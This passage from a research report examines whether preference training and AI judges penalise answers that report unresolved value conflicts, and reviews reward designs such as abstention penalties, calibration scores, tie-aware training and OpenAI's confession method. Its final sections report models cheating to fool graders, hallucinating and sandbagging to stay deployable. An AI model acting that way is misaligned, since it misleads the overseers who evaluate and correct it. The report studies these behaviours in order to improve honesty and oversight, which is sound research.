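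They found the same leaning in WildBench, a benchmark of real users' prompts. Of the 50 prompts that their reward model rated most divisive, eight were open to several readings. In six of those, one model asked for clarification, and that answer lost five times. The sample is so small that even if clarifying answers were as likely to win as to lose, they would lose at least five out of six about 11% of the time. The CocoNot scores are better evidence, though they compare different kinds of answer without holding length or quality constant.

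Together, the two results suggest that judges reward responses that survey the options and mark down responses that withhold an answer. A conflict report both surveys the options and withholds an answer. "If your hospital puts dependents first, choose Patient B; if it puts years of life first, choose Patient A" looks like the answers that scored 8.48. "I cannot decide between them" on its own looks more like the clarifying questions, but it gives the coordinator nothing to reply to.

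Judges showed the same tendency when choosing between two refusals. On divisive pairs from a dataset of harmful requests, a refusal that plainly stated a complete inability to comply won 22% of the time and lost 71% against one that didn't. Refusals that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time, and those that prescribed some other solution won 74%. The fuller conflict report both admits an inability and refers the coordinator to the ethics committee. The referral might make up for the admission, but these comparisons can't show that, because the refusals differed in other ways too.

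### Neutral when answering, decisive when judging

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) found that models that avoid taking sides in their own answers mostly do take sides when judging other answers. The researchers assembled questions without a consensus answer from ten datasets, covering moral dilemmas, personal tastes, social norms, political controversies and unsolved scientific problems, among others. Where human votes were available, they generally kept questions on which the most popular answer had at most 70% support. Each question had two opposing answers, such as yes and no.

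Five models then took on four tasks:

1. Answer the question, with an explicit option to stay neutral.
2. Score an argument for each side separately, on a ten-point scale.
3. Compare the two arguments directly, with ties allowed.
4. Judge a three-round debate between two copies of a model, again with ties allowed.

Neutrality means choosing the neutral option in the first task, giving equal scores in the second and declaring a tie in the others. These are averages over the ten datasets, each counted equally:

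| Model | Answering | Scoring separately | Comparing pairs | Judging debates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 33% | 13% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 33% | 11% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 29% | 0.4% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 61% | 61% | 6% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 38% | 0.3% | 23% |

One set of moral dilemmas resembles the kidney question. In one of them, doctors could save four patients from paralysis with a procedure that would paralyse a fifth. Across the set, Claude 3.5 Haiku stayed neutral 40% of the time when answering and 3% when comparing arguments. For GPT-4o, the figures were 84% and 39%.

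The high figures for answering depend heavily on the neutral option. When Radharapu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same moral dilemmas as open questions, its neutrality fell from 84% to 30%, but on personal tastes it fell only from 97% to 89%. So a model may stay undecided on hard moral choices largely because the prompt offers that option.

It is unclear whether the judges should have declared more ties. The prompt asked which assistant had answered the question better, and one argument about vegetarianism, for example, can be better than another even if the question is open. The researchers' reading of the transcripts somewhat supports this, since they found that judges paid more attention to reasoning and presentation than to the side taken. However, the share of ties in debates hardly changed when other models did the debating, which suggests that the decisiveness comes more from the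 judge than from the arguments. Some of the questions may also be less open than they look. One asked whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures, and the researchers acknowledge that people may disagree about what belongs on a list of open questions.

Separate scoring produced more ties than direct comparison in every model, but this was partly because the scale was coarse. Most arguments scored highly, and the winning side led by only about one point on average, so equal scores often occurred by chance.

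The study's main limitation for conflict reports is that judges only compared two opposing arguments and never scored an answer saying the matter was undecided. It shows that judges rarely answer "neither" themselves, but not how they would treat a model that did. Still, a developer who collects AI feedback by comparing "choose A" with "choose B" should expect the judge to pick one nearly every time.

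### How judges treat uncertain wording

Evidence on wording is more direct, but it comes from questions with known answers. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test called EMBER. In its main part, a judge receives a question, the reference answer and a model's answer, and marks the model's answer as correct or incorrect. The researchers made three versions of each answer, one plain, one with a confident phrase and one with a hedge. Because the judge has the reference answer, the hedge adds no information about correctness.

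Here is how often five judges accepted correct answers written by GPT-4:

| Judge | Plain | With a hedge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |

People did the same task on a sample of 100 questions, with three people for each version. Their accuracy was 87.3% on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. Given the reference answer, these people ignored the hedge, while GPT-4o and the smaller Llama model often didn't. The group is small, but the result fits the suspicion that human raters mark down hedges partly because they can't check the facts.

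EMBER also includes pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Hedging only the correct one reduced GPT-4o's accuracy at judging the pairs from 93.3% to 88.3% and Llama 3 8B's from 77.0% to 46.8%. In another experiment, Llama 3 70B compared answers from GPT-4o with answers from the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4o won 58.6% of the time with plain answers and 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to them. Warning the judge that hedges might mislead it, or having it reason before its verdict, helped only partly.

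One of the most common hedges in EMBER was "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which is close to the wording of a conflict report, but in EMBER it is always followed by an answer. A judge that rejects "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but it is Rick Lincoln" may have read the opening literally. The published averages cover all twenty hedges, so they don't show whether this one did more harm than "I'm not sure".

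Newer judges do much better. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) paired hedged correct answers with confident wrong ones for 500 factual questions. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. An explicit warning about confident phrasing raised the last two scores to about 96%. The study reports no scores for the same pairs without the altered wording, so some of the remaining errors may be unrelated to hedging.

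In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) used open-ended requests for which people had stated which answer they preferred. They rewrote the worse answer to sound more assertive and the better one to sound less so, then counted how many initially correct verdicts changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 5.9% of these verdicts and o4-mini changed 10.3%. The rates ranged from 26% to 68% for four models trained specifically as judges, and from 6% to 28% for seven reward models. These rates may be too low, because the researchers used another strong judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to discard pairs whose ranking seemed to have changed after the rewrite, which would also have removed some pairs in which the wording fooled Gemini.

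So for factual questions, a developer can avoid most of the hedging penalty by choosing a strong general-purpose judge. That may not work for unsettled questions. A strong judge ignores a hedge because it can identify the right answer, but on the kidney question neither patient is the right answer.

### What a written rubric changes

Developers often give an AI judge a rubric, much like the one for scoring replies to the kidney question. This makes the standard explicit, and it can also make a penalty on conflict reports explicit. Suppose a developer adds "gives a clear recommendation" to that rubric's three scored criteria and makes each worth a quarter of a point:

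| Criterion | Fuller conflict report | Same text, but "I would choose Patient A" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names the considerations on each side | ¼ | ¼ |
| States what the facts and rules settle | ¼ | ¼ |
| Says what would decide the matter | ¼ | ¼ |
| Gives a clear recommendation | 0 | ¼ |
| Total | ¾ | 1 |

The conflict report can't win this comparison, however carefully the judge reads it. If these totals serve as the reward, a model that starts out writing each version half the time would write the conflict report about 8% of the time after training at β = 0.1. This can happen even if nobody involved dislikes indecision, since whoever wrote the last criterion may have been thinking of questions about products such as laptops.

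Actual rubrics for moral questions are less one-sided. *MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 moral dilemmas with over 23,000 criteria written by experts in moral philosophy. About 39% of the criteria are about identifying the relevant considerations, which a good conflict report does well. Another 16% are about a helpful outcome, which the benchmark defines as clarifying the available paths and what they imply. A conflict report could meet many of those without choosing a side, but it would miss any that require an actionable recommendation. To check for bias, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, and the average scores were nearly identical (0.53 and 0.55). The rubrics therefore seem fair to both sides of a dilemma, but none of the arguments ended undecided, so the check doesn't show whether the rubrics are fair to answers that don't choose.

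A rubric can also penalize decisive answers. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes one such rubric, which OpenAI uses to detect political bias and in which the judge flags personal political expression and one-sided coverage.

The obvious way to fix the kidney rubric is to add an opposing criterion, such as "adds no weighting that the user didn't supply". The two versions then score the same, but only because the rubric counts every criterion equally, which nobody has said it should.

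*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where either of two answers can win, depending on how the criteria are weighted. In its example, someone asks how to get to campus. One answer names two ways of travelling and mentions the cost, while the other picks one way and stays within 12 words. One of the criteria that favour the second answer is "Selects one option".

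When a rubric doesn't determine a winner, a careful judge would say so, which is itself a way of reporting a conflict. Pan and colleagues tested whether AI judges do this. They told each judge which of two answers was better on each of five criteria, and instructed it to call the result undetermined if each answer was better on at least one. The instructions explicitly banned majority voting and invented weights. Six openly available models, run without step-by-step reasoning, correctly judged every case without a conflict. In the 1,345 cases with a conflict, they named a winner between 9% and 81% of the time, depending on the model.

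The researchers then swapped the order of the answers. In all 577 cases where a judge picked the same answer in both orders, that answer was better on more criteria, which matches the majority rule the researchers had banned. When the criteria split evenly, no judge picked the same answer in both orders. So if a developer using judges like these splits usefulness into "gives a recommendation", "is actionable" and "is concise", those three criteria can outweigh a single one about candour.

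Reasoning nearly eliminated the problem in this artificial setting, leaving 2 violations in 9,720 judgments. It helped less with real text. In 29.8% of 400 conflicts where the rubric didn't say how to weigh the criteria against each other, the recent model GPT-6.1-sol named a winner without stating the weighting it used. In a smaller test, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 16 of 45 cases, even though the instructions again told it not to and four human raters had agreed that each answer was better in some way.

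Even when a rubric determines a winner, the result depends on who applies it. Pan and colleagues used MultiPref to study comparisons in which one answer scored at least as well on every criterion and better on one. Raters preferred the other answer overall only 0.6% of the time when the scores were their own, but 28.8% of the time when the scores were the average of other raters' scores. People evidently interpret the same criteria quite differently, and "Is the conflict real?" is at least as open to interpretation as most.

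A developer can check a particular judge with the replies already written for testing reward models. The judge compares each pair in both orders, with ties allowed, once with the "clear recommendation" criterion and once without it. If the conflict report loses only when that criterion is present, the rubric is causing the loss. If it loses both times on unsettled dilemmas, the judge itself is biased against conflict reports, and adding judges from other companies may not remove the bias. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones tended to make the same mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

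## Changing the reward so that stated doubt can win

A developer can still change which answers it rewards, even if its raters, reward model and judge all tend to score decisive answers higher. Researchers have mostly tested such changes on questions with a right answer, where a program can check whether a guess was correct and whether the model had reason to doubt it.

### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

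Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". A model with probability q of being right scores q points on average if it answers and 0 if it abstains. Even a wild guess therefore scores higher on average than an honest abstention, unless the guess has no chance of being right, in which case they score the same.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) checked how ten popular benchmarks treat "I don't know" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Nine gave it no credit. The tenth, WildBench, is the most like preference training because it uses an AI judge with a ten-point rubric. Kalai and colleagues think the rubric may score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains made-up facts.

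Their remedy is to charge for errors. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. The average reward for answering is then

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only if q is greater than t. At t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, which is a slip.) A model that is 80% likely to be right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average by answering. At 70%, it would lose 0.2, so it does better to abstain.

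*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, points out that a grader can get the same effect by giving t points for abstaining and none for errors. It also tests Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions under several scoring rules, each stated in the question. The models abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, but when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, worse than if they had abstained on every question. Telling these models the rule was evidently not enough to make them follow it well, which is a reason to build the rule into training.

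### A separate score for abstaining

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, did this with the simplest version of the rule:

reward = +1 if correct, 0 if the model abstains, −1 if wrong

This sets t at 0.5. They trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm that samples several answers to a question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose the model samples two answers, an abstention and an error. Under a right-or-wrong reward, both score −1, so neither is above average and the model learns nothing from the pair. Under the three-way reward, the abstention scores 0 and the error −1, so abstaining becomes more likely.

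These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents to consult. The last column is what remains after correct and wrong answers:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Imitating correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| RLHF | 52.7% | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
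| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

TruthRL led to half as many errors as the right-or-wrong reward, with accuracy less than 4 points lower. Wei and colleagues score each model by subtracting wrong answers from correct ones, and this score rose from 5.3 before training to 37.2 after TruthRL. On the hardest questions, which almost no method could answer, the TruthRL model abstained 84.5% of the time.

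In this comparison, preference training (the RLHF row) left abstention unchanged, while the methods that rewarded only correct answers nearly eliminated it. Factual abstention can therefore survive preference training, at least with some preference data, which is a reason for caution about answering yes to the question in this report's title.

Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for abstaining. The model abstained 15.4% and 33.7% of the time, respectively, and scored 30.8 and 34.7, both below the version trained with a neutral reward. But that score counts an abstention as zero. If an abstention were half as useful to the user as a correct answer, the +0.5 version would score about 51.6 and the neutral version about 49.2. The best reward for abstaining depends on how useful the abstention is, and a conflict report that tells a coordinator to consult the ethics committee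 is more useful than a bare "I don't know".

Another variant is closer to what conflict reports would need. Before training, the researchers marked each question that the model had failed in all 256 attempts, and they gave a reward of +1 for abstaining on those questions. The summary score fell from 37.2 to 32.7. They attribute the drop to the fixed labels, which went out of date as the model learned. If they are right, the result is encouraging for conflict reports, because whether a hospital's rules rank age against dependents doesn't change while the model trains.

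### When training ignores the size of the penalty

A fixed penalty trains the model to use one confidence threshold, but a pub quiz and a drug dosage call for different ones. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind RewardExplainer, trained a model to follow whatever threshold the prompt states. In an earlier attempt, the model had behaved the same way at every threshold, and He and colleagues traced much of this failure to a detail of GRPO.

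GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two abstentions and two errors, a 1-point penalty for errors gives rewards of 0, 0, −1 and −1, which GRPO converts to +1, +1, −1 and −1. A 9-point penalty gives rewards of 0, 0, −9 and −9, which GRPO converts to the same numbers. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain correct answers, errors and abstentions together, and such groups were rare.

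Their method, RLEC, skips the division. Without it, very large penalties can destabilize training, so RLEC also gradually scales down the rewards at high thresholds. As the accuracy target stated in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, a 4-billion-parameter model raised its abstention rate from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, which is still short of the 90% target.

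The same problem arises when a developer rewards conflict reports using a short rubric with only a few possible scores. If a group contains only conflict reports and decisive answers, doubling the bonus for the reports may change nothing.

### A score for stated confidence

A model can also answer and say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence s between 0 and 1, and used the reward

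c − (s − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950. If the answer has a chance q of being right, the average reward works out as

q² − (s − q)²

The second term is zero when the stated confidence equals the real chance of being right, so a model gets the most reward on average by reporting that chance honestly. The remaining term, q², is largest for the answer most likely to be right. If that answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.36 when the model reports 60% confidence and 0.20 when it reports certainty.

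The logarithmic score also rewards honest confidence when used alone, but Damani and colleagues show that adding it to a reward for correctness can reward a model more for a wrong answer than for its best attempt. A model with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, even if it reported its confidence honestly, but it could earn 0 by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence.

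They trained the language model Qwen2.5 7B on questions that each need two paragraphs of evidence, after removing one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples:

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on six other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| With the confidence score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

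The new reward nearly eliminated miscalibration on the training task with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, it halved the calibration error of right-or-wrong training, but the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was still large, at 21 points. Prompting the right-or-wrong model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on the training task only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the gain came from the reward.

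*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026), a successor by an overlapping team, has the model list several answers with a confidence for each. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. In one example, a patient has a fever and is coughing up blood, and the model answers tuberculosis (0.40), pneumonia (0.30) and bronchitis (0.30).

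On a medical dataset where several diagnoses could be acceptable, the lists of three contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average. Three separate answers from a model trained with the single-answer reward contained 0.65 between them and used more than twice as much text. However, the first diagnosis on the list was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. Training a model to list alternatives can make its first choice worse, which matters to a user who reads only the first line.

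### No answer key for the kidney question

All of these rewards begin by marking an answer right or wrong. A developer could fill in the key for the kidney question in three ways, and each would teach the wrong lesson:

- If only Patient A counts as correct, the model learns a weighting that the hospital's rules don't contain.
- If either patient counts, every decisive answer is certain to be correct, so abstaining loses at any threshold and full confidence earns the most.
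- If neither counts, a decisive answer loses, but a bare refusal scores as well as the fuller conflict report.

Listing "Patient A 0.5, Patient B 0.5" doesn't help, because those numbers represent doubt about which patient is the correct one. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting answers into correct, wrong and "I don't know" is incomplete, and the 2026 version adds that an answer's real usefulness depends on context and is partly subjective.

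People can label the narrower question of whether the hospital's rules settle the case, and the confidence reward would work on those labels. If the model says it is 90% sure that the rules leave the choice open, it earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 when the label agrees and −0.81 when it doesn't. Nobody seems to have tried this. It would train the model to recognize unsettled cases, which is the first requirement in the rubric for conflict reports, but it wouldn't determine what the model should say about them.

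### Scoring a split against human choices

Human choices could stand in for the missing key. Suppose that 50% of people asked about the two patients choose Patient A, 35% choose Patient B and 15% say they are undecided. The developer asks the model to predict this split and scores the prediction by the logarithm of the share it gave to each person's actual choice. The average is

0.50 × ln(share for A) + 0.35 × ln(share for B) + 0.15 × ln(share for undecided)

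If the model states the true split, it averages about −1.00. If it says 98%, 1% and 1%, it averages about −2.31, mostly because half the people chose options it had given only 1% each.

A scoring rule with this property is called proper. As *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026) defines the term, reporting the true distribution gives the highest expected score. A simpler reward, which draws one choice from the model's stated split and pays 1 point if it matches a randomly chosen person's, is not proper:

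| Stated split (A / B / undecided) | Average points for matching | Average log score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 / 35 / 15 | 0.395 | −1.00 |
| 33 / 33 / 33 | 0.333 | −1.10 |
| 98 / 1 / 1 | 0.495 | −2.31 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 0.500 | minus infinity |

Under the matching reward, the best strategy is to assign all the probability to Patient A. *SanSi* (2026), which describes a model that chooses among listed options, likewise notes that rewards of 1 and 0 train the answer but not the probability. Its own reward subtracts the probability the model gave its answer, so training follows the Brier score. In each of three runs, calibration error was lower than with ordinary supervised training (for example, 0.071 against 0.100), and accuracy stayed within a point.

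As the last row of the table shows, the log score gives an infinite penalty to a model that assigned indecision a share of zero if even one person is undecided. To avoid this, a developer would need to set a minimum share for each option or use the Brier score.

Neither experiment tested people's choices in a moral dilemma. In *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions*, most questions had a target that put all the probability on one answer. The method should also work for questions that divide people, because the mathematics is the same, but it would train models to do something other than report conflicts.

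However, this reward favors predicting disagreement between people, which can exist even when each of them is sure. When the hospital committee splits seven to five with no member in doubt, a model earns the highest possible average score by stating "58% for Patient A, 42% for Patient B, nobody undecided." The model has described the committee accurately without reporting any indecision of its own.

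Only the share of people who answer that they are undecided is evidence of indecision, and that share depends on how the survey was run, since people can't show indecision without an option for it, such as McElfresh and colleagues' coin flip. People can also disagree about a settled case because some of them misread the rules, and a model would then be rewarded for predicting their mistake. Fine-tuning a model on people's undecided answers would have the same problems.

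So this reward suits a model that is asked how people would choose. The answer could be useful to the coordinator, as long as the model presents it as a forecast of opinion and not as its own attempt to weigh the two patients.

### Letting raters call a tie

The remaining changes keep ordinary preference training but alter the comparisons it uses. Repairing a finished reward model, for instance by removing a hedge direction, leaves those comparisons unchanged.

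The smallest change is to let raters mark ties and keep those ties in the training data. Developers often discard them. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) quotes the developers of Llama 3, who removed pairs of similar responses before DPO training.

Two statistical models from long before language models give ties a probability of their own. In the version by Rao and Kupper (1967), a rater calls a tie when the difference between two answers is too small to notice:

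P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + θ × exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

At θ = 1 this is the Bradley–Terry formula. At θ = 3, two equally good answers tie half the time. Davidson's version (1970) also makes ties most common between equally good answers, but it keeps the ratio of A's wins to B's wins the same as in Bradley–Terry.

That difference could matter a great deal to conflict reports. Suppose that of 100 raters, 24 prefer the decisive answer, 16 prefer the conflict report and 60 call a tie. Fitting each model exactly to those numbers, and training at β = 0.1 from an even start, gives:

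| Treatment of ties | Reward gap | Final share of conflict reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discard them | 0.405 | 1.7% |
| Davidson's model | 0.405 | 1.7% |
| Rao and Kupper's model | 0.253 | 7% |
| Make raters choose, at random if torn | 0.160 | 17% |

The conflict report does best when raters can't declare a tie, because raters who see no difference then choose at random, which weakens the measured preference against it. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, treat this weakening as an error. They prove that if people's preferences follow Rao and Kupper's model, forcing a choice makes every preference look weaker than it is, and they propose a correction. The correction would hurt a conflict report that is slightly behind, unless the developer also raised β.

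Ties do help when raters have no preference. Chen and colleagues show that a pair with a true 50 to 50 preference should leave the odds between its two answers unchanged. Keeping such pairs could stop a reward model from learning a preference that raters didn't have. But a tie can only preserve the existing rate of conflict reports. If the model wrote them 5% of the time before training, a perfect tie with the decisive answer would keep that rate at 5%.

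Researchers have tried tie-aware training with fairly good results. Chen and colleagues tested it on translation and summarization, treating pairs with nearly equal quality scores as ties. Adding these pairs hurt task performance under ordinary DPO but not under either tie-aware version. Liu and colleagues found that training with ties beat training without them, though language models had labelled their ties because human-labelled ones were scarce. *Reward Lightning* (2026) has people compare generated videos by choosing A, B or a tie, and uses Rao and Kupper's approach to keep the scores of tied videos close together.

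These ties are all between answers of similar quality. One of Liu and colleagues' examples is a pair of near-identical questions about what kind of running someone has in mind. A rater torn between "choose Patient A" and "choose Patient B" is in a different position, but a tie label would record both situations identically. The label would also show only that the two decisive answers deserve equal scores, not whether a conflict report deserves a higher one.

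A label reading "neither should be chosen, because the facts and rules don't settle it" would supply the missing information. The developer could turn each such judgment into two new comparisons, one in which a response reporting the conflict beats "choose Patient A" and one in which it beats "choose Patient B". There appears to be no published test of this label. The main risk is that raters would use it whenever both answers are poor, so they would need a separate option for "both answers are bad".

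### Instructions that credit a justified report

Raters can only apply a standard that they know about. Kalai and colleagues describe OpenAI's published guidance as ranking a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. That gives a rater a reason to prefer abstaining to guessing, but it doesn't help when no answer is correct. An instruction for conflicts could read:

"First decide whether the facts and rules settle the question. If they do, treat 'I cannot decide' as a wrong answer. If they don't, treat a reply as complete when it gives the considerations on each side and what would settle the question, even if it makes no choice."

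Nobody seems to have measured how such an instruction affects raters' choices. Hosking and colleagues' priming result gives the best reason for optimism, since it suggests that what raters check first affects what they reward. AI judges may not follow the instruction, because some in Pan and colleagues' tests picked a winner despite being told not to. A developer who relies on AI feedback should therefore check the judge's verdicts on labelled cases before trusting the new wording.

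The instruction also makes some ratings slower and more expensive, because a rater has to read the rules before judging the reply. Labelling the cases once, in advance, would avoid much of the extra time and expense.

### Adding pairs in which the report wins and loses

With labelled cases, a developer can write the comparisons directly. For the original kidney question, the developer marks the fuller conflict report as chosen and "Give it to Patient A" as rejected. For the version where the rules put dependents first, the developer marks "Give it to Patient B" as chosen and the conflict report as rejected.

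The two kinds of pairs should appear in equal numbers. Suppose a reward model can't distinguish settled cases from unsettled ones and can only add a constant bonus k to every conflict report. With equal numbers, the best fit is k = 0, and the reward model can improve on that only by learning to recognize whether the rules settle the case. With three unsettled pairs for every settled one, it can improve the fit without learning this, by raising k to ln 3, or about 1.1. At β = 0.1, that bonus would multiply the odds of a conflict report by 3^10, or about 59,000, even on settled questions.

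No published experiment seems to have used the reversed pairs described here. The closest pairs researchers have tried are Franzone and colleagues' legal pairs, in which abstaining wins when evidence is missing, and Leng and colleagues' pairs about stated confidence. Both had good results, but neither included a conflict between values.

Training a model to abstain on some questions can also make it abstain on questions it could have answered. In the TruthRL experiments, one comparison model learned by imitation to say "I don't know" to factual questions it had always failed, and to answer the others. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, it then abstained 91.3% of the time and got 2.4% right, although the original model had solved 83.0%. TruthRL's model abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%. The settled pairs should therefore cover many topics besides hospitals and scholarships, and include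 questions where nobody would expect a conflict. The "I cannot decide" sentence should also vary in wording, and some of the rejected answers in unsettled cases should be vague replies and refusals, so that the reward model doesn't learn to favour every reply that avoids a choice.

A reward model that learned all of this perfectly would still score only the text. These pairs can therefore teach a model when to report a conflict without teaching it to be truthful about its own position.

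## Rewarding a separate report for honesty alone

Ordinary preference training combines honesty with everything else raters care about in a single score. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to score honesty separately. The model answers the user as usual, then writes a second output, called a confession, which training rewards only for being honest about the answer.

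### How a model earns reward for a confession

The method has five steps:

1. The model answers the user, and the usual reward scores the answer for correctness, helpfulness, style, safety and so on.
2. A system message, which comes from the developer and not the user, asks the model for a confession about that answer.
3. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions and aims that the answer should have met, and analyses whether it met each one. It also lists any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls.
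4. A separate reward model scores the confession on whether the list is complete, the analysis accurate and the uncertainties covered.
5. That score trains the confession and never changes the main answer's reward.

A model that cheats on a task therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating, and gets more for admitting it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a tip line where people can turn themselves in and still keep the proceeds.

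Suppose the transplant coordinator asks who should get the kidney and the model replies, "Give it to Patient A, who has more years of life to gain." A good confession might look like this:

| Instruction or aim | Met? | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommend a patient | Yes | The answer names Patient A. |
| Consider both age and dependents | No | The answer mentions only age. |
| Show no more confidence than the rules support | No | The answer doesn't say that the rules leave the choice open. |

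Under "uncertainties and conflicts", the model could add: "Age is a reason to choose Patient A, and the children are a reason to choose Patient B. The rules don't rank either reason above the other. I chose by years of life gained, a weighting the coordinator did not supply."

If raters prefer a decisive answer over one that reports the conflict, the model still gets the higher reward for answering decisively. It then earns the confession reward by disclosing what the answer left out.

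A judge can check all of this confession against the prompt and the answer except "I chose by years of life gained", which is a claim about how the model reached its choice. "I could not decide and picked one because the coordinator wanted a name" would be just as hard to check. So confessions should show that a case is unsettled more reliably than they show whether the model was undecided.

### What OpenAI's tests found

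OpenAI trained a version of its reasoning model GPT-5 Thinking to confess. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers used confession training 25% of the time, on different examples from those they used for task training.

DeepLearning.AI's article *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that researchers then ran 12 evaluations. These covered following instructions, resisting attempts to bypass the model's safety rules, answering accurately, and attempting an impossible task, writing a script that takes essentially no time to run. In 11 of them, when the model misbehaved, it confessed at least half the time.

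In OpenAI's headline result, the model misbehaved without confessing in only 4.4% of all cases, averaged over the evaluations. The share of misbehaviour it failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be 10% if the model misbehaved in 44% of cases, but 50% if it misbehaved in 8.8%.

The breakdown for the five evaluations of hallucination, in which a model states made-up facts, is more informative:

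| | Confessed | Did not confess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11% | 42.2% |

These shares add up to 95.3%, so any rates calculated from them are approximate. The model reported about 93% of its hallucinations, but it also reported hallucinating in about 21% of the cases where it hadn't. A model with the same false-positive rate for conflicts would report an unresolved conflict in about a fifth of settled cases.

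Training seems to have helped only moderately, partly because GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well when asked. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved training run. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, the trained model was significantly more likely to admit that the behaviour had made it fail an objective, instead of saying it was unsure whether the behaviour had occurred.

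Results appeared to get worse on one evaluation, which tested sandbagging (deliberately performing badly) by telling the model that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. After training, the model often admitted to submitting wrong answers without saying that it did so to stay under the limit. Most of these cases were borderline, but they fit the worry about the kidney confession, that a model may admit its answer ignores the children without revealing why.

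None of Barak and colleagues' evaluations appears to have scored whether the model disclosed a conflict. The confession has a field for conflicts, and the training reward covers it, but each evaluation looked for one specific bad behaviour. If the model mentioned that behaviour only under "uncertainties and conflicts", the researchers did not count it as a full confession. Some evaluations concerned the instruction hierarchy, but in those cases the conflict was already settled, and the model's fault was obeying the wrong instruction.

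OpenAI also found that nearly all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. This is a discouraging hint, because a model can't list an ambiguity it has overlooked. But these were failures to admit misbehaviour, so they are only weak evidence about how often the model would miss a conflict in a hospital's rules.

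### Why honesty might be the easiest way to score well

A model that can trick the judge of its main answer could presumably try to trick the judge of its confession too. Barak and colleagues argue that it usually won't, because honesty pays better there. They imagine a programming problem that the model has a 10% chance of solving and a 50% chance of faking well enough to fool the grader. Faking it is the better strategy for the main answer. In the confession, a denial might again fool the judge half the time, but an admission with evidence might convince the judge 90% of the time. Honesty earns more whenever

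P(judge accepts the true confession) > P(judge accepts the false one)

They give two reasons to expect this. A model that knowingly cheated can easily show how it did so. A judge can also verify a fault the model points out more easily than it can search the whole answer for faults.

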